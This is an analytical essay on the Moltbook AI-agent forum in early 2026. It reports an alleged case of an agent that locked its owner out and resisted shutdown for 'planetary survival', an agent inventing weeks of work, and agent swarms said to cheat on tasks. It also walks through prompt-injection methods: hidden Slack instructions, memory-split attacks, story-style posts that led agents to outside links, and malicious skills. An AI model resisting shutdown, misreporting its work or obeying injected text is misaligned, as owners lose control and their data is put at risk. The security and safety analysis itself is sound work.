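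Alexander suspected that people were steering agents more directly when a project lasted for days. His reason was that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about four hours, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. He argued that a person could invent a religion and write its manifesto in four hours, but couldn't build an active following. Most projects on Moltbook died almost immediately, but the religion Crustafarianism was an exception. The owner of the agent that founded it, who posts as rk, stressed that the agent had acted independently, but Alexander said he doubted this.

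Alexander called his conclusion a guess "without conclusive evidence", and he partly recognised a gap in the argument. Time horizons come from programming tasks and may not apply to preaching. An agent can also continue a long project in short steps if its instructions include a reminder to do so at every heartbeat. Alexander gave the example of an agent whose prompt is "keep working at this religion". That would still count as human influence, but the person wouldn't have to intervene again.

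### The agent told to save the environment

One story that weekend was about an agent that had supposedly acted against its owner. The version that spread widely came from Kat Woods, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. In it, an X user known as Waldemar gave his agent, which posted as "sam_altman", the goal "save the environment". The agent flooded Moltbook with long comments telling other agents to save water by writing less. When people complained and Waldemar tried to stop it, he found that he couldn't log in to any of his accounts.

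Waldemar posted about the crisis on X as it happened. He asked for help because the agent had stopped answering in chat, then reported that he couldn't connect to the machine it ran on, a friend's Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer). In a Moltbook post, the agent gave its reasoning as "Planetary survival > Admin privileges." After about four hours, the friend answered his phone and unplugged the computer. Waldemar announced that the agent was dead and that he was taking a break from social media.

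There is good evidence for the spam. Woods had seen the comments, and so had janus, a pseudonymous researcher who has long studied how models behave when they talk to each other. Alexander found comments from the account on hundreds of posts, though he described them as attempts to trick other agents into switching themselves off. The evidence for the lockout is much weaker. It consists of Waldemar's tweets and the agent's post, which Waldemar could have written himself or told the agent to write. Woods had seen the post only as a screenshot and couldn't find the original. She wrote to Waldemar asking whether the story was a hoax, and he hadn't answered when she published.

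Woods thought the story looked real. She argued that models in safety tests had taken drastic steps to avoid being switched off, so locking a person out was entirely plausible. Those tests make the story easier to believe, but researchers constructed their scenarios, and they can't show what happened on one Raspberry Pi.

Alexander didn't believe it at all. He wrote that the lockout was far beyond the intelligence and initiative of any other OpenClaw agent he had seen, and asked who would give an agent the prompt "save the environment". He called it performance art. His first objection is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that can run commands on a computer needs only a few of them to change a password, though locking someone out of all his accounts would be harder. A small computer running a very busy agent can also stop accepting logins because it is overloaded, and the agent might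 then have invented a heroic explanation. Neither of them raised this possibility.

Others took positions in between. Janus thought the episode could be a very well executed joke but leaned slightly against that, then suggested that a joke might have got out of its owner's control. The AI news blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with this last suggestion, guessing that Waldemar had set up the episode on purpose and that it had then gone further than he intended.

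The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #68* included the story in a list of troubling agent behaviours. It said the agent "allegedly" locked its owner out and had to be unplugged, and acknowledged further down that pranksters or owners might be behind such posts. A reader asked in the comments whether there was any convincing evidence that it wasn't a prank. The spam is established, but without the computer's records the lockout is unconfirmed. The commands the agent ran would show whether it had changed a password, and the messages it received would show whether someone had asked it to.

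### Mowshowitz's reply: virality selects for fakes

Mowshowitz disagreed with Woods's argument that people couldn't make this sort of thing up, and accepted that any particular viral post might be an invention. But he thought that "most of Moltbook is mostly real". He wrote that the more viral a post was, the more likely it was to be fake in some sense. People who want attention or customers write posts that are meant to spread, and readers then share the most startling ones. On this view, the screenshots on X were close to the worst possible sample of what agents were writing.

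People also appear to have manipulated Moltbook's rankings. An agent called Shellraiser declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, by far the most on the site. Alexander pointed out that Moltbook didn't have that many AIs, so someone must have found a way to fake votes. The likely reason was a cryptocurrency named after the agent, with a supposed market value of $4.35 million.

The volume and content of the ordinary posts suggest that bots wrote many of them. Platformer found it credible that bots had written much of the site, given the number of posts and Alexander's experiment with his own agent. Claude's known drift towards "cosmic bliss" would also explain why consciousness was such a popular subject. People had little to gain from forging a dull comment about a coding job. Mowshowitz quoted an X user called joyce, who claimed that half of the apparent bots weren't bots, but he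 gave no evidence for the claim.

Mowshowitz also argued that the fakes mattered less than the critics supposed, because most were close copies of things models had really done elsewhere. Platformer gives an example from 2024, when janus ran a project called Act I in which bots talked with people and with one another. The bots attempted to stage a revolution, then backed out and tried to cover up the evidence. This is a fair reason to keep studying such behaviour, but it doesn't make the viral posts better evidence, because the evidence here comes from Act I and not from Moltbook.

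His main claim is plausible, but that week's findings couldn't confirm it. Stewart and the reporters checked posts because they had gone viral, so the known fakes were naturally viral ones. Nobody had checked a similar number of obscure posts to see whether fakes were rarer among them. Three screenshots are also too few to estimate the share of fakes even among viral posts.

A proper test would compare a random sample of posts from the whole site with the posts that people shared most on X. Moltbook's upvotes would not be a suitable measure of popularity, given what happened with Shellraiser. To place each post in one of the four degrees, researchers would need the agent's persona file, its owner's messages and a record of what the agent did just before posting. If Mowshowitz is right, forged, typed and ordered posts should make up a much larger share of the most-shared posts than of the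 random sample.

Most of those records were on the owners' computers or in their chat apps, and owners with something to hide would be the least willing to share them. In his first tour of Moltbook, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander had suggested that the site might use Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-generated. Pangram could help find posts that people had typed, but it couldn't show whether an agent was following an order or had chosen its own topic, since a model writes the words in both cases. Li later used the timing of posts, which required no private records.

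## 31 January to mid-February: security researchers point to exposed data and hijacked agents

While people on X argued about who had written the posts, a few security specialists examined the underlying software to learn what an outsider could do to the agents and, through them, to their owners.

Jamieson O'Reilly, the hacker who had tricked Grok into verifying a Moltbook account, had been attacking OpenClaw since before the forum became famous. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* links his discovery on Moltbook to this earlier work. In one test, he uploaded a skill called "What Would Elon Do" to ClawHub, the site where OpenClaw users share skills, and used a script to add 4,000 downloads so that it looked popular and safe. Anyone whose agent used the skill saw a message saying they had just been harmlessly hacked.

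O'Reilly told Schlicht about the Grok trick and offered to help. Schlicht replied that he was "just going to give everything to AI" and asked for whatever O'Reilly had, so O'Reilly sent instructions for the AI. A day passed without another reply. O'Reilly then found a much worse fault, an open database containing the access token of every agent on the site.

404 Media published the story on 31 January. Its staff had seen the list of tokens and, with O'Reilly's permission, used the fault to update his Moltbook account. Gal Nagli of Wiz independently found the same database within minutes of browsing the site. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, Nagli described the fault to Moltbook's maintainer at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and the last repair came at 01:00 on 1 February.

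Moltbook needed four repairs because closing one gap left others open. After the first two had protected the tokens, the owners' details and the private messages, Nagli found that he could still rewrite any post on the site. He changed one to read "responsible disclosure test". The next repair blocked such edits, so he could not change it back.

Moltbook also went offline and reset the agents' tokens so that any copied tokens would stop working. Li, who later treated the shutdown as a natural experiment, dates the restart to 3 February.

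### A database that anyone could read and alter

Moltbook stored its accounts, posts and messages with Supabase, a database service popular with new developers. Wiz stresses that it is normal for a website of this kind to include a key in the code it sends to every visitor's browser, where anyone can find it. Rules called row-level security are supposed to protect the data by limiting which records a visitor may read or change. Moltbook's tables lacked working rules, so the public key gave any visitor the powers of an administrator. O'Reilly said two short database commands would have protected the tokens.

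Schlicht had written on X the day before that he "didn't write one line of code" for the site. Programmers use the term "vibe coding" for this practice, in which a person describes the software and an AI writes it. Ami Luttwak, a co-founder of Wiz, called the fault a classic result of vibe coding. But O'Reilly welcomed newcomers who build software this way, and pointed out that experienced developers had been making similar mistakes for decades. The fault was ordinary, but this case was unusual because the accounts belonged to programs, some of which could also open their owners' email and files.

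Wiz gives these figures for what was exposed:

| Exposed data | Amount | Use to an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Access tokens | about 1.5 million | Posting and sending messages as any agent |
| Email addresses | about 35,000 | Contacting or deceiving the people behind the accounts |
| Private conversations between agents | 4,060 | Reading them, along with any passwords or keys they contained |
| Owner records | about 17,000 | Connecting agents with people |

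Some of the private conversations contained working credentials for other companies' services, including plain-text keys for OpenAI's models. Anyone who copied a key could run up charges on the owner's OpenAI account. Closing Moltbook's database would not have stopped this, because only the owner could cancel the key.

An early Reuters story, which Carrier Management (2026) carried on 2 February, mentions the email addresses of "more than 6,000 owners". This differs from both the 17,000 owners and the 35,000 addresses, probably because the figures count different things. Wiz found 29,631 of the addresses in a separate table of people who had signed up for early access to a product for developers. Adding Reuters's 6,000 owners brings the total to a little over 35,000. The remaining owner records probably had no email address, and the query that Wiz printed selects only records that have one.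 Neither Wiz nor Reuters explains the difference.

The fault gave sceptics another reason to distrust the viral posts. 404 Media wrote that anyone who knew about it could have published whatever they wanted, and Wiz raised the same doubt about votes and karma, the site's reputation score. One record that Wiz printed belongs to an agent called KingMolt, which had a karma of 502,223 and only 18 followers. But neither 404 Media nor Wiz reported that an intruder had written any of the famous posts. Anyone who had found the key could have forged a post in an agent's name, but the open database doesn't show how many people had found it before O'Reilly and Nagli.

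### Eighty-eight accounts per owner

Wiz reported an average of 88 agents per owner, based on 1.5 million registered agents and 17,000 owners. This is good evidence that the homepage's count of registered agents overstated the number of independent participants.

The average is a poor guide to how many accounts a typical owner had, partly because the total includes Nagli's test accounts. Fortune put these at a million and Neowin at more than 400,000. Without them, the average falls to about 29 using Fortune's figure or about 65 using Neowin's. Some of the other accounts probably had no owner on record, since claiming them was optional.

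Most of the accounts had never written anything. By 31 January, the day Nagli looked at the database, David Holtz had counted only 6,159 agents that had posted or commented, little more than a third of the number of owners. Some people were certainly running several active agents, but the ratio of 88 agents per owner doesn't show that each owner ran that many of the agents whose posts people were reading.

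It also cannot show who chose the words. If anything, a person would find it harder to dictate posts for 50 agents than for one.

### What the repair could not fix

The repair closed the database. Agents still went to Moltbook to read text by strangers, and many of them had access to their owners' private affairs. Simon Willison had a name for this danger before OpenClaw existed. In mid-2025 he described a "lethal trifecta" of three abilities that make an agent unsafe when it has them all:

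- access to private data, such as emails, files and passwords
- exposure to untrusted content, such as web pages or messages from strangers
- a way to send data out, for example by email, by posting or by opening a web address

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how an attack could work in the office chat program Slack. An attacker posts a normal-looking message in a public channel, with an instruction hidden in characters that people can't see. Later, a member of the channel asks OpenClaw to summarise recent conversations, and the agent reads the message. If it mistakes the hidden text for an instruction from its owner, it may look for a password and send it to the attacker. This technique, called prompt injection, doesn't require the attacker to contact the agent directly.

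Taking away any one of the three abilities would prevent this theft. But an agent on Moltbook had to read strangers' posts and could publish its own, so its owner could control only its access to private data. Some owners bought a separate Mac mini for their agent to protect their main computer. Willison noticed that they were still connecting the agent to their private email, so it still had all three abilities.

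Models resist some of these attacks, and Willison thought the latest models were better at it. But *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* cites joint work by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who tested 12 recently proposed defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. It also cites an audit in which OpenClaw scored only 57% for robustness against prompt injection. An owner therefore could not count on the agent to notice an attack, although the score depends on which attacks the auditors chose and doesn't mean that 43% of real attacks would succeed.

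Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) added a fourth ability, persistent memory. The security company published its warning on 29 January, a day after Moltbook's launch. An ordinary prompt injection has to work when the agent reads it. An agent that remembers what it has read for weeks gives the attacker more time:

1. The attacker splits an instruction into several pieces, each harmless by itself, and puts them in different messages or web pages.
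2. The agent reads the pieces on different days and saves them in its memory.
3. Something later leads the agent to recall the pieces together, and it carries out the complete instruction.

A filter that checks each message separately could miss an attack split across several messages. According to Palo Alto Networks, OpenClaw made the problem worse by storing web pages, the owner's commands and the output of skills in the same way, without recording how far to trust each. The company sells protection against such attacks and described no case of one being carried out. Still, its argument rests on how OpenClaw's memory worked, which others could check.

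### One site, thousands of readers

Moltbook brought these vulnerable agents together. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* calls the risk of prompt injection "structural" on such a network, because one bot's output becomes another bot's input. An agent that follows a planted instruction might repeat it in its own posts, where other agents would read it. Most of the agents also seemed to run on the same Claude model, so text that fooled one would probably fool many.

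An attacker could have reached the agents in three ways. Anyone with an account could publish a post and hope that agents obeyed it. Until the repair, an intruder could also rewrite posts that agents already trusted or had voted to the top. The most powerful way was to control the file that Moltbook told agents to fetch and follow every few hours, a risk Willison had warned about on 30 January. The attacker would not have needed to trick the agents, because their owners had already agreed to let them follow the file.

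Wiz proved that outsiders could rewrite posts but didn't report that they could change the instruction file. News coverage sometimes confused the two. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, wrote that "potentially millions of agents" could automatically act on instructions inserted into a post. Only some thousands of agents were reading the site, and many of those would have ignored a crude instruction. The instruction file remained a risk after the database was safe. Snyk (2026), a software security company, audited the Moltbook skill on 19 March and found that it still contained directions for agents to fetch and follow remote instructions.

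Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told Kantrowitz (*MoltBook Is A Warning*, 2026) that a poisoned prompt could spread through a swarm of agents "in seconds". That may be true of agents that constantly exchange messages, but an agent that followed Moltbook's rules visited every four hours, so most infections would have taken hours to pass from one agent to the next. Agents that replied to mentions immediately could have passed them on faster.

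Sailesh Mishra of Palo Alto Networks was more interested in how hard such a spread would be to notice. He wrote in *The Moltbook Case and How We Need to Think about Agent Security* (2026) that a post, reply or upvote looks harmless by itself, but many together can amount to a campaign. To recognise one, an operator would need to know who was behind each agent, what the agent was allowed to do and whether its current action made sense. Moltbook had little of this information. Owners could write limits into the persona file and decided what the agent had access to, so Mishra's claim that the agents set their own limits is less convincing.

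### What attackers and researchers had done

Actual theft and damage were much harder to find than warnings about them. The clearest criminal activity was on ClawHub. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, cites an OpenSourceMalware report that found 14 fake skills uploaded within days. Their uploaders presented them as cryptocurrency trading tools, but the skills infected computers. One reached ClawHub's front page and got users to paste in a command that downloaded a program for stealing data or emptying cryptocurrency wallets. These attacks on OpenClaw users didn't depend on Moltbook, and in the front-page case the attackers deceived people rather than agents.

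In their *Risk Assessment Report: Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of Simula counted 506 prompt injections on Moltbook in the first 72 hours. A single actor made 61% of the attempts to get agents to send commands to the site. Riegler and Gautam concluded that manipulation between AIs was "both effective and scalable". Their counts support "scalable", since one account could produce so many of the attempts, but are weaker evidence for "effective" because they don't show how many agents obeyed. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) uses a broader measure and finds that 18.4% of posts contain language that could prompt another agent to act, but this would include honest technical advice.

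After the repair, Stav Cohen and Joao Donato of Zenity Labs, an AI agent security company, tested whether agents would act on a stranger's post by publishing posts with links to a website they controlled. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* reports that more than 1,000 different agent endpoints, meaning the connections that agents use, visited the website from over 70 countries within a week. The researchers had used several accounts and coordinated upvotes to get noticed, and other agents soon published their own versions of the posts.

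Cohen and Donato also tested different kinds of text in a laboratory, on agents running GPT-5.2 and two Claude models. The agents largely ignored simple prompt injections but responded much better to posts that told a story, such as one titled "I audited the Agent Mesh. Here is what I found." They responded particularly well to posts that ended with a question and mentioned heartbeats or skills, words that already appeared in the agents' instructions.

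The experiment shows that a stranger could get many agents to do something outside Moltbook, but not that the same agents would have given up their owners' passwords. Opening a link is a normal part of reading a forum, while models are trained to refuse to send out passwords. The researchers deliberately stopped at the harmless visit, and said that a criminal could have included far worse instructions. Some agents would probably have followed these, but we can't tell how many from the visits.

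Other searches found only limited damage. *Form Without Function* (2026) searched public posts for patterns typical of private data and found a few credentials, including four GitHub tokens, which can give access to a programmer's code. It also checked a small sample of the cryptocurrency transactions that agents mentioned. In several cases the transaction happened well before the post, so the post could not have caused it.

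By mid-February, researchers had taken over an account with permission, altered a live post and sent many agents to a website. Criminals had infected computers through fake skills. Nobody had shown a prompt spreading across Moltbook and being used to steal from the agents' owners, though victims may not have noticed or reported it.

### Marcus and Karpathy tell people to stay away

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote in *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once* that he rarely gave advice about particular products, but that his advice to anyone who cared about the security of their device or their private data was "don't use OpenClaw. Period." He also warned against using a friend's computer if OpenClaw was on it, since any password typed there might be at risk, a danger he called "CTD", for "chatbot transmitted disease".

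Marcus had warned the US Senate in May 2023 about AutoGPT, an earlier program that let a language model act on the internet. It was popular for a few weeks, until users lost patience with its loops and invented facts. He expected OpenClaw to make similar mistakes but last somewhat longer. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel told him, half joking, that OpenClaw was "basically just AutoGPT with more access and worse consequences".

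Hamiel also gave Marcus his best technical argument, which is that OpenClaw agents work above the protections that keep programs apart on phones and in browsers. Normally, one app can't freely read another's files, and a website can't read what the user is doing on a different site. But an OpenClaw agent acts as the user, so it can open the bank's website and the email account if the user can, and text it finds in one can affect what it does in the other.

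Marcus's rule was sensible for most people at the time, but stricter than his reasons require, because those reasons apply much less to an agent on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it than to one with broad access to private data. O'Reilly, who knew the faults better than almost anyone, called the risks "manageable" rather than solvable. He advised owners to give an agent only the access it needed, read a skill before installing it and keep the agent away from other systems. Few people who had installed OpenClaw in a weekend were likely to do all of this, which is an argument for Marcus's simpler advice.

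Andrej Karpathy's warning received more attention because he had been so enthusiastic. His "dumpster fire" remark comes from his longer post, which Ma dates to late on Friday 30 January, before 404 Media had published anything about the database. Roytburg's article of 2 February quotes the remark after describing Wiz's findings, which could suggest that the leak had changed his mind. In the same post, Karpathy said he had run his own agent only in an isolated environment and "even then I was scared", and he advised people not to run the software on their computers. O'Reilly later told 404 Media that the token for Karpathy's agent was in the open database with all the others, so an intruder could have promoted a cryptocurrency scam in the agent's name.

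Karpathy called Moltbook a "dumpster fire" and conceded that a lot of its activity was fake, but he still held that such a network was new and its effects hard to predict. He accepted that he might be overhyping what people were seeing on the site that day, but denied overhyping large networks of autonomous agents in principle.

The security findings fit this second position quite well. He had predicted that text would spread like a virus, and something similar happened when other agents began to copy Zenity's posts.

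### Were the alarming posts a distraction?

Nolan wrote on 3 February that, according to security researchers, "the spectacle is a distraction" from the exposed data and malware. The people she quoted were somewhat less dismissive. George Chalhoub, a professor at University College London, called the conversations "mostly performative" but thought the site was a live demonstration of what security researchers had warned about. He asked what would happen once such agents managed a company's systems or financial transactions. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security called Moltbook a wake-up call.

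There are good reasons to put security first. A hijacked agent does the same harm whatever its attitude to people, if it has one. Owners could immediately reduce the risk from prompt injection by disconnecting an agent's email account, but they could do little about the manifestos except watch. Until the repair, the manifestos were also especially poor evidence of what agents wanted, because a stranger with a copied token could have posted them.

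These security findings don't show how agents tend to behave when nobody has hijacked them. Agents on a perfectly secure forum could still deceive their owners or encourage one another to do something harmful, and we can't estimate how likely that is from the database fault or a count of prompt injections. Researchers would have to watch agents that outsiders had not tampered with, and see what they did with real tools as well as what they wrote.

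Agents can also cause trouble without an attacker or any hostile aim. In mid-February, Fortune (2026) pointed to owners who give OpenClaw more authority than they realise. OpenClaw decides when to use skills and how to combine them, so a small mistake in its permissions can have large effects. Whether this leads to damage depends partly on how readily the agent takes drastic steps and whether it asks first.

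Zenity's experiment suggests that the two subjects are harder to separate than Nolan's word "distraction" implies. The agents mostly ignored blunt commands but followed links in posts that read like a fellow agent's story, so an attacker could use the same willingness to join in a story that made Moltbook such a spectacle. Platformer put it better than Nolan by listing the security nightmare as one of five ways to think about Moltbook, several of which could be true at once. O'Reilly's advice also applies to more than one of them, because an agent that can read a company's code but can't change its servers will do less damage if a stranger hijacks it or if it makes a bad decision itself.

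## Early February: the dispute over whether role-played hostility is evidence

Agents probably wrote some of the hostile posts without being told to. But identifying the author could not settle the separate dispute over whether such posts were evidence of danger. A model may write a threat because it is inclined to carry it out or because the threat fits the story other agents are telling, and the wording can be the same in both cases.

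### The imitation argument

Simon Willison told the New York Times that the posts resulted from how chatbots learn, in a passage he reproduces in *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*. He said chatbots learn from vast collections of text, including dystopian novels, so when one bot wonders whether it is conscious and others reply, "they just play out science fiction scenarios" from their training data. He called most of the result "complete slop". When the reporter, checking facts, described him as "intrigued" by the bots, he suggested "entertained" instead, because he had seen this kind of thing in earlier projects.

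The Economist's article *A social network for AI agents is full of introspection—and threats* (2026) points to a different part of the training data. Its "humdrum explanation" for the impression of sentience is that models have read huge numbers of social media conversations and may simply be mimicking them. The two explanations are compatible, since the agents could have learned their grievances from science fiction and their style of complaining from Reddit.

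This is a good argument against treating a manifesto as a sincere statement of intent. A post is strong evidence of a hostile disposition only if a hostile model would be much more likely to write it than a harmless one. If both models were trained on the same stories about robot rebellions and both are posting on a forum for AI agents, they may be almost equally likely to write it, which would make the post very weak evidence.

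But the argument explains only where the words came from. Models also learn to program by imitating text, and the programs they write still run. Scott Alexander made this point in his second Moltbook article on Astral Codex Ten, published on 2 February. He used the researcher janus's theory that everything a model does is a kind of pretence. A chatbot that gives someone a pasta recipe is playing a helpful assistant, but the person can still cook from the recipe.

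The agents were also selective about what they imitated. Alexander visited AgentChan, a copy of the notoriously offensive forum 4chan, and found that agents had picked up its style of quotation but weren't especially offensive. Agents on MoltHub, a parody of a pornography site, weren't especially pornographic either. Their safety training was most likely holding them back. This restraint makes the purge manifestos harder to explain by the setting alone. Perhaps the models treated the manifestos as harmless fiction, or the agents' owners had asked for something shocking.

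### What models had already said to each other

Much of Moltbook's stranger material was familiar to people who had watched models converse. Anthropic had reported their "cosmic bliss", and Alexander's first tour on Astral Codex Ten describes two agents in an Anthropic experiment, one running a vending machine and the other supervising it. Staff sometimes woke to find the pair had been "dreamily chatting all night" about "eternal transcendence".

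Alexander also saw a resemblance to "Spiralism", a group of vague faiths about light and awakening that AIs had developed in conversations with users. Adele Lopez had described them earlier. In some versions, the human partner is the "Flamebearer", who helps the AI awaken. Moltbook's agents produced a similar religion, Emergence, and Alexander concluded that the agents didn't need the human partner. The University of Melbourne compares the drift to what happens when a user keeps telling an image generator that its picture isn't awesome enough, until it shows dogs flying through galaxies.

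In Kahn's article, a former senior Facebook researcher compares the alarm to a panic in 2017 over bots that were supposedly building a "secret language".

These earlier cases make it less likely that owners had told their agents to write most of the posts about consciousness, because models had talked this way when nobody was trying to go viral. They also mean that one more such post adds little to what researchers already knew. Zvi Mowshowitz accepted this only for the small group of people who followed such experiments. He thought Moltbook's scale and chaos still made it a valuable experiment.

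The precedents explain the religions much better than the hostility. Two Claudes left alone together drift towards bliss rather than talk of extermination, and the closest precedent for a revolt is the brief, abandoned revolution in janus's Act I project. On Moltbook, *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found 21 expressions of pro-human sentiment for every anti-human one over nine days. Hostility was therefore unusual even among these agents, and a general tendency of models to behave strangely when they interact doesn't explain it.

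### Alexander's test: real causes and real effects

Alexander thought that people could make progress without knowing whether the agents were conscious or "really" cared about anything. He proposed to judge a post by its connections with the world outside Moltbook:

- Real causes: the post reports a true state of affairs, and the agent wrote it because of that state of affairs.
- Real effects: the post changes what agents do elsewhere.

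Alexander's example of checking for a cause is an agent that complains about having to work on a cryptocurrency site. He would check whether it is working on one, then whether it complains more when the project has many bugs or its owner keeps changing his mind. The agent's "hatred" of the job can also be tested. Suppose the owner later tells it to make money and suggests either another cryptocurrency site or an online shop. If agents that have complained tend to choose the shop, Alexander would call them annoyed by cryptocurrency work and leave it to philosophers to decide whether they feel any irritation.

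As an example of effects, Alexander imagined a religion that forbids agents to use tools on the Sabbath. It would count if a programmer who had sent an agent to Moltbook for fun then found that it wouldn't use tools one day a week. He also cited a real proposal, by an agent called ClaudeAlliance, for a strike that the agents provisionally set for 1 March. Because they could hardly refuse to work for their owners, they would strike against the companies that supply their models by switching to open-source models for 24 hours. Alexander wrote that even a small strike would move him towards regarding Moltbook as "interestingly 'real'".

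| Case | What would make it real | What Alexander had found by 2 February |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about a cryptocurrency job | The job exists, its problems make complaints more likely, and the agent later avoids such work | Nothing, since the example was hypothetical |
| Religion with a Sabbath rule | Agents stop using tools that day in their ordinary work | The rule was hypothetical; two actual religions had dozens or hundreds of adherents |
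| Strike on 1 March | Agents switch models for 24 hours | Two other agents had offered to join, and eudaemon_0 was watching |

Alexander argued that the test partly removes the difference between role-play and reality. He imagined a man at a Renaissance fair who plays a barbarian warlord so faithfully that he recruits a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor, at which point it hardly matters to the townspeople whether he is still acting.

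Some of Alexander's readers thought he had set consciousness aside too easily. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader argued that human consciousness was supposed to be what gives the universe its value, so the matter shouldn't be left to philosophers. Another wrote that consciousness makes the difference between a tool and a person with rights. Alexander had said in a footnote that the question matters but was not the subject of his post. His test can help people judge whether an agent is dangerous, but it can't show whether anyone is harming the agent.

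### "Not too real yet"

Alexander's verdict was "not too real yet". He thought the typical agent was following a prompt such as "write something interesting", and doing so very well. But the agents soon abandoned most of what they founded, which he attributed to their time horizon of about four hours. One or two other agents wrote "I will help" in response to a few projects, with no lasting effect. He compared the agents to a barbarian who would be real if he could gather a horde, but can't.

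There were small exceptions. One agent offered a dollar in cryptocurrency to any agent that reviewed its owner's product and then posted about it. At least one agent seemed to have done this and been paid, and Alexander was willing to believe that it did so without human help. Zenity's later experiment, in which posts led agents to open an outside website, also had real effects. But neither case involved hostility, and both tasks took very little time.

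The first of his three caveats was that the verdict was probably temporary, because time horizons were doubling every five months. At that rate, a four-hour horizon would grow to 16 hours in ten months and to about a working month in a little over two years, at least for programming tasks.

The second was that any change would come quickly. Moltbook was four days old and already had 100,000 posts, and people or agents had built companion sites within hours of thinking of them. Once agents could trade cryptocurrency by themselves, for example, he expected tens of thousands of them to do so on hundreds of sites.

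Alexander's third caveat concerned safety training. Some agents were doing "a pretty good simulacrum of evil plotting", and he believed that the fake plotting would become real if they became more competent. But their training was supposed to prevent that. He didn't know whether the agents would stop once a plot became serious and say it had only been a game, or whether a forum of AI agents was so different from an ordinary chat that the training no longer worked properly.

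### Acting as if

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, was much more impressed. In *The Bots are Awakening* (2026), on Marginal Revolution, he argued that AIs are "acting as if" they have wants and goals, and that for many questions, though not all, it doesn't matter whether those wants and goals are real. He called them "newly landed alien intelligences" and thought that superintelligence was emerging from a network of machines instead of a single one.

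Tabarrok and Alexander reach different conclusions, but both ignore inner experience and look at behaviour. Alexander's test has a stricter standard for what counts as acting, and Tabarrok's two main examples don't meet it because neither shows an agent acting on a goal it came up with itself. In the first, an agent controlled an Android phone, but its owner had installed the skill and connected the phone, so the post doesn't show that the goal was the agent's own. In the second, eudaemon_0 asked for private messaging but reported doing little to get it beyond using and recommending its owner's app. Alexander saw the network as thousands of agents pursuing separate projects with only superficial connections.

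Mowshowitz objected to a common dismissal, which he summarised as saying that we told the bot to pretend it was alive and now it says it's alive. He called such responses "bad takes". He expected people to go on setting up dangerous situations for agents, by accident or on purpose, so it is worth knowing how far models will go when an owner tells them to play a villain. The dismissal is still a valid objection to the narrower claim that the agent came up with the villainy unprompted.

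Platformer also treats the talk as evidence, arguing that how bots talk can reveal something about how well their values match people's. This seems right when researchers have many posts and know the prompts, because they could compare how readily different models join in a call for extermination, but a single screenshot is much less useful.

The same disagreement returned later in the year over actions that agents had certainly taken. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of agents at OpenAI that coordinated to cheat on tasks and gain internet access. *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* (Newport, 2026) calls the explanation for these swarms "relatively mundane". An ordinary explanation for agents' behavior doesn't make its effects less real.

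### Evidence from outside the forum

Alexander's test is hard to apply to Moltbook because most of the necessary evidence is outside the site. It would require comparing an agent's complaint about a job with its actual work, or a Sabbath rule with what the agent did on the Sabbath. Alexander could check only a few public traces. He confirmed that a tweet mentioned by one agent existed and found the Reddit comment behind Emma's story, but he also caught an agent inventing weeks of work.

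In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), Luo, Zhang and colleagues later matched 10,659 agents with their owners' accounts on X and compared the two on 43 features, including topics, moral vocabulary, emotion and sentence length. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. This was also true of agents without a public profile description. The researchers also found that 34.6% of the agents revealed personal information about their owners, such as details of their work, health or finances.

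Ordinary posts therefore often had causes outside Moltbook. But the resemblance doesn't show that an agent's account of its day was true, and a post would also resemble the owner if the owner had secretly typed it. Luo and colleagues argue that agents can't have influenced their owners because the tweets came first. However, they collected each owner's latest tweets on 7 February and did not exclude those written after the agent joined. Some owners may have been tweeting about Moltbook by then.

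Real effects can also mislead observers about an agent's intent. If several agents had switched models on 1 March, their owners might have told them to. Alexander wrote that an agent instructed to organise a strike is only executing an order. *When Agents Talk* makes the same point about security. An owner can configure an agent to manipulate or spam others, and the agent's behaviour is then little evidence of any intent of its own.

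The four prompts Alexander found on X are too few to show what owners generally wanted. Even if he had drawn them at random and all four had been the same, the true share of such prompts could still have been slightly under half, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Unable or unwilling

A lack of effects is also ambiguous. An agent that wants to strike on 1 March but forgets the date will behave the same that day as one that was joking. Alexander attributed the failures mainly to lack of ability, so he expected the verdict to change. If he was right, the failures are almost no evidence of what the agents were disposed to do, and they are not reassuring.

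His hypothetical examples would separate the two better than the projects he observed. Building a church takes sustained work, but keeping a Sabbath only requires an agent to remember a rule and leave its tools alone. Choosing an online shop over a cryptocurrency site is easier still. If an agent professes the Sabbath rule, has it in its instructions and uses tools anyway, lack of ability is a poor explanation, and the profession was probably just talk. A strike falls between these cases, because the agent needs a reminder and permission to change its model, but not the month of continuous work that Alexander's remark about time horizons might suggest.

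Researchers could run such tests on hostility without endangering anyone by letting agents take part in a hostile thread, then giving them a simple, harmless-looking chance to work against a pretend owner. They could compare these agents with others that had read about gardening. Moltbook had no such comparison group.

### Does an unusual setting weaken safety training?

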